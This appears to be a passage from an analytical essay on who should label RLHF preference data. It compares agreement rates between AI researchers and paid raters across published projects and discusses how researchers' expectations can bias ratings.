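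*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers did not aim "to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean. They mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". They looked at the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data and chose whom to keep mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They later found that crowdworkers agreed poorly with Anthropic's researchers. Under extension, this would have counted against the crowdworkers, but here it did not. Coyne classes the project as evidence.

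The researchers' judgment still influenced the labels. Bai and colleagues gave crowdworkers sample answers with verdicts on them. One answer quoted a flight price of $317, which the model could not have known, and the instructions called it "a terrible response". The researchers also discussed difficult cases with selected crowdworkers on Slack. They did without gold labels largely for practical reasons. Such checks were hard to apply to open-ended conversations, and the researchers expected to find better methods later.

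### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Coyne uses the Slack channel as a minor example of self-defeat, where parts of a project work against each other. The researchers wanted the crowdworkers' own judgment but diluted it with their own, though Coyne grants that this may have been necessary to run the project.

Some guidance makes raters' labels better evidence by giving them facts, such as that the model can't look up flight prices. But Anthropic also told raters that the AI should always be polite and friendly, which is an instruction about what to prefer. It could have decided the vote in the paracetamol example.

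Fragmentation happens when instructions don't make clear whose standard raters should apply. Some raters then imitate the designers, some guess at public opinion and some follow their own taste, and the reward model trains on a mix of all three. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT's instruction to ensure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and suggests that such wording may partly explain why raters often disagree.

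The full InstructGPT instructions defined each quality and explained how to trade one off against another. But in borderline cases, raters were supposed to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They were therefore reporting their own preferences, though the project had hired them partly for agreeing with researchers. All 19 raters who answered a survey said it was clear what they were supposed to do, but they could have found the instructions clear without noticing this conflict.

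Misattribution occurs when a developer's public account of the labels doesn't match how the project worked. Suppose a company says its model reflects what people want, but researchers dropped every rater who disagreed with them. If the model causes harm, the company can appear to share the blame with the raters even though it kept control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". The three projects above are poor examples because their papers describe what the researchers did in some detail. The danger is greater when a dataset has no such description.

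### Prescriptive and descriptive labels

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply one belief, which the dataset's creators write into guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they give their own beliefs. The researchers consider both legitimate but argue that a project should choose one, because labels collected without a choice are neither a survey of people's views nor the product of a consistent rule.

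They tested the difference between descriptive and prescriptive labeling by randomly dividing 60 people into three groups of 20, who all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group applied detailed guidelines. A control group got the same question as the prescriptive group, but with only a short definition of hate speech.

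| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's 73.9% agreement is not far above the 67% or so expected by chance, given its kappa of 0.20. The control group matters most for the fragmentation argument. Its members had an official-sounding question and a short definition, yet they agreed no more than people giving personal opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts. Apparently they still relied on their own views. That supports Coyne's worry about thin instructions, at least for hate speech. The prescriptive group's high agreement shows that people can apply a shared rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule is good.

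Prescriptive annotation resembles extension, but it relies on a written guideline that anyone can read and object to. Extension also covers a rater who has learned the designers' taste through months of feedback that nobody wrote down. Descriptive annotation can serve either as evidence about a community's views or as authority. The labels could be identical in both cases, and only the developer's obligation to follow them would differ.

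Both of those uses assume that raters have views to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often don't, and that people make up an answer on the spot or read the same question differently. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This weakens the case for treating any label as the public's view. But it isn't a reason to prefer researchers' labels, because researchers can also make up preferences on the spot. And when a filter changes that many verdicts, the researchers who decide how much inconsistency to tolerate also influence what counts as harmful.

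### The case for developer judgment

The best argument for letting developers set the standard is consistency. If different raters label questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, the model can end up blunt about one and evasive about the other, which doesn't help users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that specific policies reduce variation across similar prompts, and that a public standard helps people tell whether a behavior is a mistake or intended. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

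Developers also know things about their models that raters may miss. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. A researcher who knows that models invent links is right to correct this preference. But knowing how models fail doesn't make her an expert on medicine or on how a frightened patient wants to be spoken to.

Coyne adds that developers have a stake, including their reputation, in how their products respond, and that extension keeps responsibility with them. The first point is persuasive for tone, especially where users can ask for a different one. It is much weaker for political questions, where one company's choice can affect people who never agreed to use its product. Coyne also warns that extension risks elitism and paternalism because it gives the decision to an "arbitrary few".

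The argument from responsibility has two weaknesses. An AI company can be responsible for a model trained on a public panel's choices, just as a carmaker that relies on an outside laboratory is still responsible for its brakes. Outsiders also can't hold developers to account unless they can see what the developers decided. They can see this in a published rule, but not in a few hundred researcher labels mixed into a dataset under anonymous worker IDs.

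## How much researchers and paid raters disagree

Adding researcher labels to a dataset changes little if paid raters would have picked the same outputs. Few projects have measured how often the two groups agree. Most of the figures below come from papers published from 2019 to 2023, and they vary with the comparisons people saw, the number of options and how each project chose its raters.

### Two authors and a hundred queries

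The most complete measurement, though small, comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who sent 5% of their queries to five Scale raters each. They later checked two tasks, choosing the happiest continuation of a story ("sentiment") and choosing the best summary of a Reddit post ("TL;DR"), by sampling 100 of the repeated queries and having two authors label each one. Every query offered four outputs from the original language model, so people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

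| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two paid raters | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a paid rater | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other far more often than the raters did, but still picked different outputs on almost four queries in ten. They explain that choosing among four flawed summaries means weighing an inaccuracy in one against a missing point in another, which they found hard to do consistently.

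On sentiment, an author agreed with a rater slightly more often than two raters agreed with each other, as you would expect if the authors had the same taste as the raters and took more care. On TL;DR, an author agreed with a rater less often than two raters agreed with each other, so the raters apparently had something in common on that task that the authors didn't share.

The main text of the same paper contradicts this table. It gives 38% for sentiment and 46% for TL;DR as the rates between authors and raters, but in the table those are the rates between two raters. Somebody probably copied the wrong row, since the table lists all three kinds of pair with a margin of error for each. Survey papers have since repeated the version in the text. The mistake hides the odd result on TL;DR, where authors and raters agreed least.

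### A measure of the gap

The three rates can be combined into one number for how differently the two groups choose. For a single query, let a₁, a₂ and so on be the probabilities that a randomly drawn researcher picks each option, and let b₁, b₂ and so on be the same probabilities for a paid rater. Two independent researchers agree if both pick option 1, or both pick option 2, and so on. This gives

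A(researchers) = Σ aₖ²

A(raters) = Σ bₖ²

A(cross) = Σ aₖbₖ

where A(cross) is the chance that a researcher agrees with a rater. The squared distance between the two sets of probabilities is Σ(aₖ − bₖ)², and multiplying out the bracket turns it into the three agreement rates:

gap = A(researchers) + A(raters) − 2 × A(cross)

The same equation holds for averages over many queries. The true gap is zero only if the two groups have the same choice probabilities on every query, though an estimate from a small sample can be negative.

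Suppose 80% of researchers and 50% of raters would pick the first of two answers. Two researchers then agree 68% of the time, while two raters, or a researcher and a rater, agree 50% of the time. The gap is the sum of the two within-group rates minus twice the between-group rate, or 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. With two options, the gap is always twice the squared difference between the groups' probabilities, here 2 × 0.3², so a gap of 0.18 means the groups differ by 30 percentage points.

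From the table in Ziegler and colleagues' paper, the gaps are:

- Sentiment: 0.62 + 0.38 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.12
- TL;DR: 0.61 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.38 = 0.31

Each gap has a standard error of about 0.11 if the errors in the three rates are independent, which they probably aren't quite, because all three rates come from the same queries. The sentiment gap is about one standard error from zero, so it could easily be due to chance. The TL;DR gap is nearly three standard errors from zero. Raters would produce a gap that large by moving 39% of their choices from the researchers' favorite option to another one.

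If the main text were right and the table's first two rows were swapped, the gaps would be 0.30 for sentiment and 0.07 for TL;DR. That would mean the two groups differed over happy stories and agreed about summaries, the reverse of what the table shows.

### Careless raters or different taste?

The gap can be positive even when raters and researchers like the same things. If the raters sometimes click at random, their choice probabilities are flatter than the researchers', and the formula counts this as a difference.

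The same three rates allow a rough test of a simple model. Suppose each rater judges exactly as an author would on a fraction s of queries and picks at random on the rest. After 25% is subtracted from each rate to account for chance, agreement between an author and a rater should be s times the agreement between authors. Agreement between two raters should be s² times the agreement between authors, because neither rater can be picking at random.

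On sentiment, two raters agreed 13 percentage points more often than chance, and two authors agreed 37 points more often, so s² is 13/37, or 0.35, and s is 0.59. An author and a rater should therefore agree on 25 + 0.59 × 37, or about 47%, of queries. They actually agreed on 44%, which is well within the margin of error. The sentiment figures are consistent with raters sharing the authors' taste but guessing on four in ten queries.

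By the same calculation, an author and a rater should agree 52% of the time on TL;DR, but they agreed 38% of the time. That shortfall is about two and a half standard errors, so carelessness is a poor explanation. Ziegler and colleagues noted that some raters may have checked accuracy quickly by looking at whether a summary copied the source. That shortcut would produce this pattern if many raters used it and the authors didn't.

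### What the formula assumes

The gap formula treats the members of each group as interchangeable and independent, but the same two authors labeled all 100 queries and had worked on the project together. If they had already decided together how to handle some of the difficult trade-offs, their agreement would overstate how often two researchers agree independently, and the calculated gap would be too large.

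Discussion among researchers can substantially increase the gap. Stiennon and colleagues found that their researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. If two groups have identical taste and any two people agree 73% of the time, the gap is zero. If the researchers then talk and copy one another's choices until they agree with each other 95% of the time, but still agree with the raters only 73% of the time, the formula gives a gap of 0.95 + 0.73 − 1.46 = 0.22.

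The three rates also have to be measured on the same items. Agreement is higher on easier ones, so measuring one rate on easy items and another on hard items can create or hide a difference between the rates.

### The next summarization project

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on pairs of summaries instead of sets of four. They left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably raised the agreement rates.

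| Comparisons | Researcher and rater | Two researchers | Two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both summaries from one supervised model | 77% ± 2 | 73% ± 4 | – |
| Training data | 73% ± 3 | – | 72% |
| Main evaluations | 73% ± 3 | – | 73% ± 2 |

In the first row, raters seem to agree with researchers more often than researchers agree with each other. This is possible only if raters agree with each other even more often, because the gap can't be negative and so the cross rate can't exceed the average of the two within-group rates. If researchers really agreed 73% of the time, two raters would have to agree at least 81% of the time on these pairs, well above their rate elsewhere in the project. The four-point difference is smaller than its standard error, so chance is the simpler explanation.

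No row has all three rates. Combining the researchers' 73% from the first row with the training-data rates gives a gap of 0.73 + 0.72 − 1.46 = −0.01, or about zero. But the researchers' rate comes from different items, and their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, which would give gaps of −0.09 and 0.06. Sampling error adds roughly 0.07 in either direction, so the two groups could still typically differ by 20 percentage points or more in how often they would pick a given summary.

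Combining raters gives better evidence that the two groups shared a standard. On training comparisons with enough repeated labels, a single rater agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If researchers and raters were all trying to pick the same summary and each independently succeeded 83% of the time, any two of them would agree on 72% of pairs, and a majority of three raters would agree with a researcher on 78%. The real comparisons differed in difficulty, so the close match is partly luck, but it suggests that a difference in taste between the groups explains little of their disagreement.

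Both projects had people judge summaries of Reddit posts. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it allows a rough comparison of agreement when people choose among four options and when they choose between two. The calculation here assumes that people used all the options equally often.

| Kappa | Ziegler and colleagues, TL;DR | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 0.48 | 0.46 |
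| Two raters | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| A researcher and a rater | 0.17 | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with each other about as often in both projects, but raters' agreement with researchers rose to the same level in the second. Between the two projects, OpenAI had begun supervising its raters closely and stopped asking them to label very quickly.

### Raters chosen for agreeing

The near-zero gap in Stiennon and colleagues' project was intended, because the project kept raters partly for agreeing with researchers. It shows that OpenAI could find and train people who judged summaries as its researchers did, but it can't show that Reddit users, or people in general, would judge them that way.

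In the made-up hiring test described earlier, when two answers differed only in length, the researchers picked the shorter one 85% of the time, while the applicants as a whole were evenly split. The gap between researchers and applicants is 2 × 0.35², or about 0.25. The test then removes everyone who prefers longer answers, which reduces the gap between researchers and raters to zero without changing anyone's preferences.

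*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Peking University screened raters from a local data firm before using their labels to train a model to be helpful and harmless. Candidates had to match the research team's answer keys at least 90% of the time, and 70 of about 200 passed. The other 130 or so may have been careless, or they may have disagreed with the researchers about harm. The project didn't collect their labels, which would have been the best evidence of a gap between researchers and raters.

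The researchers then checked at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. The reported "approval rate" of at least 90% is therefore partly a result of this acceptance rule.

The 90% figure also can't be an ordinary agreement rate. Two raters in this project agreed on which answer was more helpful 69% of the time. If researchers agreed with raters 90% of the time in the sense used above, two researchers would have to agree with each other at least 111% of the time. Most likely, an inspector who sees a rater's choice on a close pair will often accept it, even if she would have chosen the other answer herself. The inspected batches may also have included easier judgments, such as whether a single answer was safe. Either way, approval rates make researchers and raters appear to agree more than independent labels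 would.

Dai and colleagues saw a danger in pushing for complete agreement, which they thought could add the research team's own biases.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who passed a screening test and produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group from the same suppliers, hired without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The difference is more than twice its standard error and the opposite of what one might expect. Screening for agreement with researchers evidently didn't produce raters who agreed unusually often with each other. The paper compares these rates with the 73% agreement between researchers in the summarization project, but that was a different task. Without a rate of agreement between researchers and raters on InstructGPT's own data, how much they disagree is unknown.

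Some evidence suggests that raters' preferences carried over to other raters. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the fifth group 69.6%. Unscreened raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but they came from the same suppliers as the screened raters, so even they are a weak stand-in for the public.

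### Crowdworkers whom nobody filtered for agreement

Anthropic's 2022 project is more informative about ordinary raters, because Bai and colleagues didn't select crowdworkers by how they labeled. They later compared labels on about 320 examples, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time. That is a kappa of 0.26 if both answers were equally likely to win, compared with 0.46 for Stiennon and colleagues' training data.

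Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor compared with the rates in the summarization and InstructGPT papers. Only the summarization rate is directly comparable, since the InstructGPT rate measures agreement between pairs of raters. But the summarization raters had trained on a narrow task with a fairly clear goal, while Anthropic's crowdworkers chatted about anything they liked and decided for themselves what counted as helpful.

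How far the preferences of researchers and crowdworkers differ depends on how often people agree within each group, as well as on the 63% agreement between the groups. If two researchers would also agree 63% of the time, and so would two crowdworkers, then the groups have the same preferences and the examples were hard. If the rate within each group were 73%, the groups would typically differ by 32 percentage points in how often they pick a given answer.

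One result suggests that a good part of the disagreement was noise. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model, which they fine-tuned to predict crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on many people's labels averages out their individual mistakes. If the disagreement had come mostly from a preference the crowdworkers shared, the model would probably have learned that preference and disagreed with the researchers too. But the model had also gone through an earlier round of preference training, which may have moved it closer to the researchers. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the 320 examples were unrepresentative, because the model's accuracy on them was several points below its usual level.

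They report a similar pattern on a separate set of test comparisons from Anthropic, which have fixed right answers. People in another company's study matched those answers 75% of the time on average, and Anthropic's reward model matched them 86% of the time.

Raters still disagree after a project screens out careless ones with a test that doesn't favor anyone's taste. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, recruited people through the research platform Prolific. Fifty people took a qualifying test of ten pairs whose answers were easy to tell apart, and the project hired 16 of those who got at least nine right. Four of them then judged each pair in the main study. Their agreement rates ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. That 15-point range within one group of raters exceeds the difference between Anthropic's 63% and OpenAI's 73%, so the mix of prompts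 alone could account for much of the difference between two projects.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Many paid raters are now experts in the subject they rate, so a developer may have researchers, experts and crowdworkers to compare. MultiPref is well suited to comparing experts with crowdworkers because it has two labels from each group on each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. Each pair allows one comparison between experts, one between crowdworkers and four across the groups.

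For a single item, the gap formula gives crude results:

- Both experts pick A and both crowdworkers pick B: 1 + 1 − 0 = 2.
- All four pick A: 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.
- Each group splits one against one: 0 + 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1.

The average over many items is still accurate. If experts and crowdworkers have the same preferences, the twos and the minus ones cancel out. With 10,000 items and no ties, the standard error would be below 0.01, and a developer could detect a typical difference of about 9 percentage points. With the 100 queries that Ziegler and colleagues used, a developer could detect only a very large difference.

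*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured disagreement in MultiPref but pooled all four raters. About 39% of pairs had "diverging preferences", meaning that raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11% of pairs, one rater thought the first answer was significantly better and another thought the second was significantly better. Weighted kappa was 0.268.

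They found less disagreement in HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with three to five crowdworkers per pair. Raters diverged on 24% of pairs, and weighted kappa was 0.389. Their analysis included labels that NVIDIA had dropped from its public release because raters disagreed too much. NVIDIA calculated its much higher kappa for the later HelpSteer3-Preference after removing such labels.

MultiPref includes experts and has the lower kappa, but this comparison can't show whether disagreement between experts and crowdworkers is the cause, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, their raters and the question raters were asked. MultiPref also used people's education to determine expertise. A degree may help a rater judge an explanation of quantum mechanics, but it is unlikely to help her choose between two poems about refried beans, the subject of one of the dataset's prompts.

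### Knowledge and taste

Zhang and colleagues read the disputed pairs to find out why people disagreed. They made a list of causes from 100 examples in each dataset, and then three members of the team classified 50 new examples from each. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
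| Layout, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors and invented facts | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

The classification depends on researchers' judgment, and the three researchers agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Even so, length came up two to three times as often as errors. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and few are mistakes.

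A researcher's extra knowledge helps with only some of these causes of disagreement, such as when an answer contains an error that most people would miss. Bai and colleagues give an example from Anthropic's test comparisons, in which someone asks how the US presidential election works. One answer contains an admission of ignorance and a suggestion to search Google. The other is long and confident, but it gives the number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. The correct numbers are 538 and 270. The reward model trained on crowdworkers' labels gave the wrong answer a much higher score. A rater who doesn't know the numbers or check them could easily prefer it too.

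Someone who knows the numbers should be able to convince the others by pointing to a source. Another pair from MultiPref has a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer about gold and silver necklaces, and no source can show which is better. If researchers and raters disagree on that pair, the researcher's label is just one more opinion, and the developer has to decide whose opinion the model should follow.

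### Time, background and the question asked

Time pressure probably contributed to the low agreement in Ziegler and colleagues' project. They needed labels while the model was training, and Scale changed its usual quality checks partly to provide them very quickly. For each TL;DR query, a rater had to read a post and four summaries. Stiennon and colleagues sent out large batches and paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished. Raters also wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities. Agreement with researchers rose, but so many things changed at once that it is impossible to tell how much the extra time contributed.

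A cleaner test would be to give some paid raters two minutes per comparison and others ten, with the same items and instructions. If the gap between researchers and raters closed with more time, the developer could pay for that time and wouldn't need researcher labels.

Agreement depends partly on what raters are asked. Dai and colleagues collected preferences for the same set of answers in two ways. Raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Researchers' approval was at least 90% with separate questions and below 80% with a single overall question. To give an overall preference on a detailed answer to a dangerous request, a rater has to weigh the detail against the danger, and people make that trade-off differently.

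When raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, they don't have to trade one off against the other, but someone still has to do so later. In Safe RLHF, the researchers set a limit on harm and trained the model to be as helpful as possible within it. Raters also found it hard at first to separate the two qualities, so the researchers wrote guides with examples. So although agreement was higher, the researchers had more influence over what the separate questions meant and how to combine the answers.

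Asking for a score instead of a choice creates other disagreements. In an earlier version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues had raters score outputs from 1 to 10. Two good raters could rank the outputs in the same order but give them quite different scores. Scores also drifted during training as raters got used to the model's changing outputs.

The effect of a labeler's background is harder to separate from the effect of being a researcher. Of the 21 raters who answered Stiennon and colleagues' voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a degree. Bai and colleagues recruited their Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and *HREF* accepted only native English speakers from three countries. An AI lab's researchers are likely to differ from such groups in nationality, schooling and income as well as in their knowledge of the project. Some of the disagreement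 between researchers and raters could therefore be a difference between, say, Californians and Filipinos, which would also appear between two groups of paid raters from those places. To find out, a developer would need to record every labeler's background, including the researchers', and compare researchers with raters who resemble them in everything except their role.

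## What expecting a result does to ratings

Researchers who label outputs usually know which result their team hopes for, and paid raters usually don't. Someone who has spent a year making a model less long-winded may judge a short answer and a long one differently from a rater who has never heard of the project. An expectancy effect is a shift in recorded judgments caused by what the rater, or the person instructing the rater, expects to find.

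A researcher's expectations can affect a preference dataset in two ways. She may rate outputs herself while knowing the hypothesis. She may also pass her expectations on to paid raters through her instructions, examples and feedback, and through the answers she rewards with pay or more work.

Most of the evidence comes from other fields, where people scored animals, patients or photographs. Researchers could test the effect on preference comparisons by showing two groups of their colleagues the same pairs of answers and telling each group that a different model was its own, but such experiments are hard to find.

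### The same animals under two stories

Tuyttens, de Graaf and colleagues (2014) ran a similar experiment with veterinary students and farm animals. They trained the students to record positive and negative interactions between pigs, to score how hard cattle were panting, and to describe the emotions of hens using a fixed list of terms. The students then scored two copies of each recording, one with true information about the animals and one with false information. The researchers had slightly altered one copy so that the students wouldn't recognize it.

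The animals behaved identically in both copies, so a consistent difference in the scores had to come from what the students were told. Students recorded a higher ratio of positive to negative interactions when they believed the pigs came from a line bred for sociability. They scored cattle as panting harder when they thought the day was 5 °C warmer than it was. They also saw more positive and fewer negative emotions in hens that supposedly lived on an organic farm, and the size of this shift was related to what the students thought of organic farming.

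Training in the scoring methods evidently didn't keep the students' expectations from affecting their ratings, and they had much less at stake than a researcher has in her own model. But they were beginners, and Tuyttens and colleagues caution that they may not represent practicing animal behavior scientists.

### Two assessors, the same patients

Medical trials give an idea of the size of the effect among professionals. In some trials, one assessor knows which patients received the treatment, another doesn't, and both judge the same patients. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials of this kind in three meta-analyses. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives their results for outcomes that require judgment:

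| Kind of outcome | Unblinded result compared with blinded result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Odds ratio 0.64 times as large | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Score on a scale | 0.23 standard deviations more favorable | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Time until an event | Hazard ratio 0.73 times as large | 0.57 to 0.93 |

A smaller ratio makes the treatment look better. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and blinded assessors find that half the patients in each group fail to recover. If unblinded assessors agree about the untreated group, an odds ratio of 0.64 means they put the failure rate in the treated group at 39%, moving about 11 of every 100 treated patients from failure to recovery.

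*Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes the yes-or-no result as a 36% exaggeration (1 − 0.64), which doesn't mean that assessors changed their verdict on 36% of patients. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* puts the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

A separate analysis that mixed objective and subjective outcomes found essentially no effect, with a ratio of 1.01 and an interval from 0.90 to 1.13. The objective outcomes could have diluted the effect, because an assessor has little to decide when the outcome is a death. The analysis also counted trials with unclear blinding as unblinded, so some assessors in that group may not have known who got the treatment. Choosing between two answers by their tone is more like judging whether a patient's depression seems to have eased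 than like recording a death. Checking the answer to a sum is more objective, so I expect researchers' hopes to influence it much less.

### Pigeons and the limits of the evidence

Some reported differences in biology are very large, but they come from weaker comparisons. Kardish et al. (2015) cite a finding that when researchers estimated how much animals had eaten of woody plants, unblinded methods gave figures nearly 500% higher than blinded ones. Comparisons between studies that used different methods can also reflect differences in the plants, the sites or the people doing the work. Keaney, Jones and Mulder (2024), in *An undergraduate classroom experiment illustrates an effect of observer bias*, call such comparisons indirect evidence and mention reviews that found no observer bias.

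They tried to create an expectation themselves by emailing each student a 60-word story before a class. The story, chosen at random, said that some pigeons were either nearly starving or overfed. Everyone then watched the same 62-second video of about 200 pigeons, estimated how many were feeding, and counted the pecks of two birds of their choice. At the end, the students reported whether they had expected hungry or full birds.

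The randomly assigned story had no clear effect on either measure. Students told that the birds were overfed counted 15.8% fewer pecks, but the interval ran from 41.8% fewer to 22.6% more. The large effect appeared only when Keaney and colleagues grouped the students by the expectation they reported. Those who said they had expected full birds counted 36.9% fewer pecks.

That 36.9% may not be the effect of expecting full birds. The students answered after watching the video, and 24 of the 81 reported the opposite of the story they had received. A student who had counted very few pecks might well have concluded that the birds were full. Only comparing students by the story they were randomly assigned rules this out, and that comparison was too imprecise to exclude either a sizeable effect or no effect. A short email also poorly reproduces the hopes a researcher has for a model she has worked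 on for months.

The pigeon experiment did show how much it matters who picks the items. Birds that never fed made up 34% of a random sample but only 10% of those the students chose to watch. Partly for this reason, students who expected hungry birds recorded about 11.4 pecks a minute, against a flock average of 1.3. A researcher who chooses the prompts for a comparison could similarly pick ones where what she is looking for tends to happen, which could skew the results even if she labels every pair fairly.

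Scientists tend to think expectations affect other people's work more than their own. Tuyttens, Stadig and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion of applied ethologists on expectation bias*, surveyed people at an ethology conference before and after a talk and workshop on expectation bias. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents rated the risk of bias at about 3 for objective methods used by someone with no expectations and about 8 for subjective methods used by someone with strong ones. Yet both before and after the talk and workshop, they thought expectations had influenced their own results less than their peers' results in similar research. By that standard, Ziegler and colleagues were unusually cautious when they declined to publish most of the labels they had given their own models' outputs.

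### Rosenthal's rats

The most famous experiment on expectancy effects is harder to apply to preference labels. Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave 12 students five rats each to train in a maze. The rats differed only by chance, but Rosenthal and Fode told half the students that theirs were bred to be good at mazes and the other half that theirs were bred to be bad at them. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1997), in *People studying people*, report that the rats described as good at mazes learned significantly better, and that a second experiment at Ohio State University with a different learning task had the same result.

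Rosnow and Rosenthal think the rats really did perform differently, and that the students didn't just score them generously, since they found no sign that students had falsified results. According to an article in Scientific American (1968), the students with "bright" rats said they had handled them more, and more gently. Keaney and colleagues, however, cite the experiment as a case of biased estimates. Both explanations could be true, because the same student handled the rat and recorded its runs.

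If the rats' behavior changed, the experiment is weak evidence about a researcher who compares two stored answers, because her expectations can't change the answers. It is more relevant when raters chat with a model live, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. A researcher who expects a model to do well might ask it clearer questions or give it another chance after a bad reply, and the model would then produce better text for her to rate.

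The effect may also have been small. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a page on Gwern.net, describes the differences between the two groups of rats as barely statistically significant. The tests on animal videos and on patients are better evidence about ratings, because everyone in each test judged the same thing.

### Why hiding the model's name isn't enough

Evaluators often hide the models' names and show the answers in random order. This stops a rater from favoring a name or a position on the screen, but a researcher who helped build one of the models may still recognize its style. Ziegler and colleagues' main summarization model, for example, mostly copied sentences from the source, so anyone who knew this could probably spot its summaries. Researchers can recognize other models by the length of their answers, their headings or the way they refuse a request.

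Psychological trials have a similar problem because a patient may mention the therapy during an interview. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, a review of 52 trials, found that all 18 with assessor-rated outcomes reported blinding, but five didn't explain how they kept assessors from learning which treatment patients had received.

Recognizing which model wrote an answer can bias a researcher's choice when two answers are close in quality. If one is plainly better, an honest researcher will choose it whichever model wrote it. In a close call, she may read an extra caveat as careful if her own model wrote it and as padding if the rival did. Both readings are defensible, and she may not notice that she is applying two standards. Because she hopes the same model will win each time, her errors on close calls mostly favor that model.

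Suppose two models are equally good, and 30% of comparisons are close calls. The researcher's model wins half of the clear comparisons. Without any expectation it would also win half of the close calls, but her hopes raise that to 65%. Its overall win rate becomes

0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.545

or 54.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this puts her model 0.18 points ahead of an equally good rival.

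The 65% is invented, but a 30% share of close calls is plausible. On about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, raters disagreed and at least one of them had a firm preference.

Collecting more labels doesn't fix the error. With 100 labels, the standard error of the win rate is about 5 points, so a lead of 4.5 points could easily be luck. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and the same lead is nine standard errors from zero. The extra labels bring the researcher no closer to the truth, but they make the wrong answer look much better supported. Rosnow and Rosenthal compare this kind of error to a grocer who always weighs grapes with a thumb on the scale. Averaging many weighings reduces the random error, but the average still includes the weight of the thumb.

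Adding more raters doesn't help if they all expect the same thing. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N rays, and many scientists reported seeing it. During a demonstration, the physicist R. W. Wood secretly removed a prism from the apparatus, and Blondlot's assistant kept announcing readings that depended on it. Five researchers from the same team might likewise agree closely about which answers are better because they share an expectation.

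Hiding the model's name helps less the better the researcher can guess which model wrote which answer. If she guesses correctly on a fraction q of close calls and favors the wrong model on the rest, the bias shrinks from 4.5 points to 4.5 × (2q − 1). At 80% accuracy it is 2.7 points, and it disappears only at 50%, when she is guessing at random.

This example applies to comparisons between different models. In training data, both answers often come from the same model, so a researcher labeling them can't favor one model over another. The researcher's expectations can still affect these labels if they concern a feature of the answers, for instance if the researcher wants to show that people like answers with fewer caveats. Labels from tests between models also sometimes become training data, as they did in Ziegler and colleagues' project.

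### How expectations reach paid raters

Around 1904, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans did worse when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward as he started tapping and straightened up when he reached the right number.

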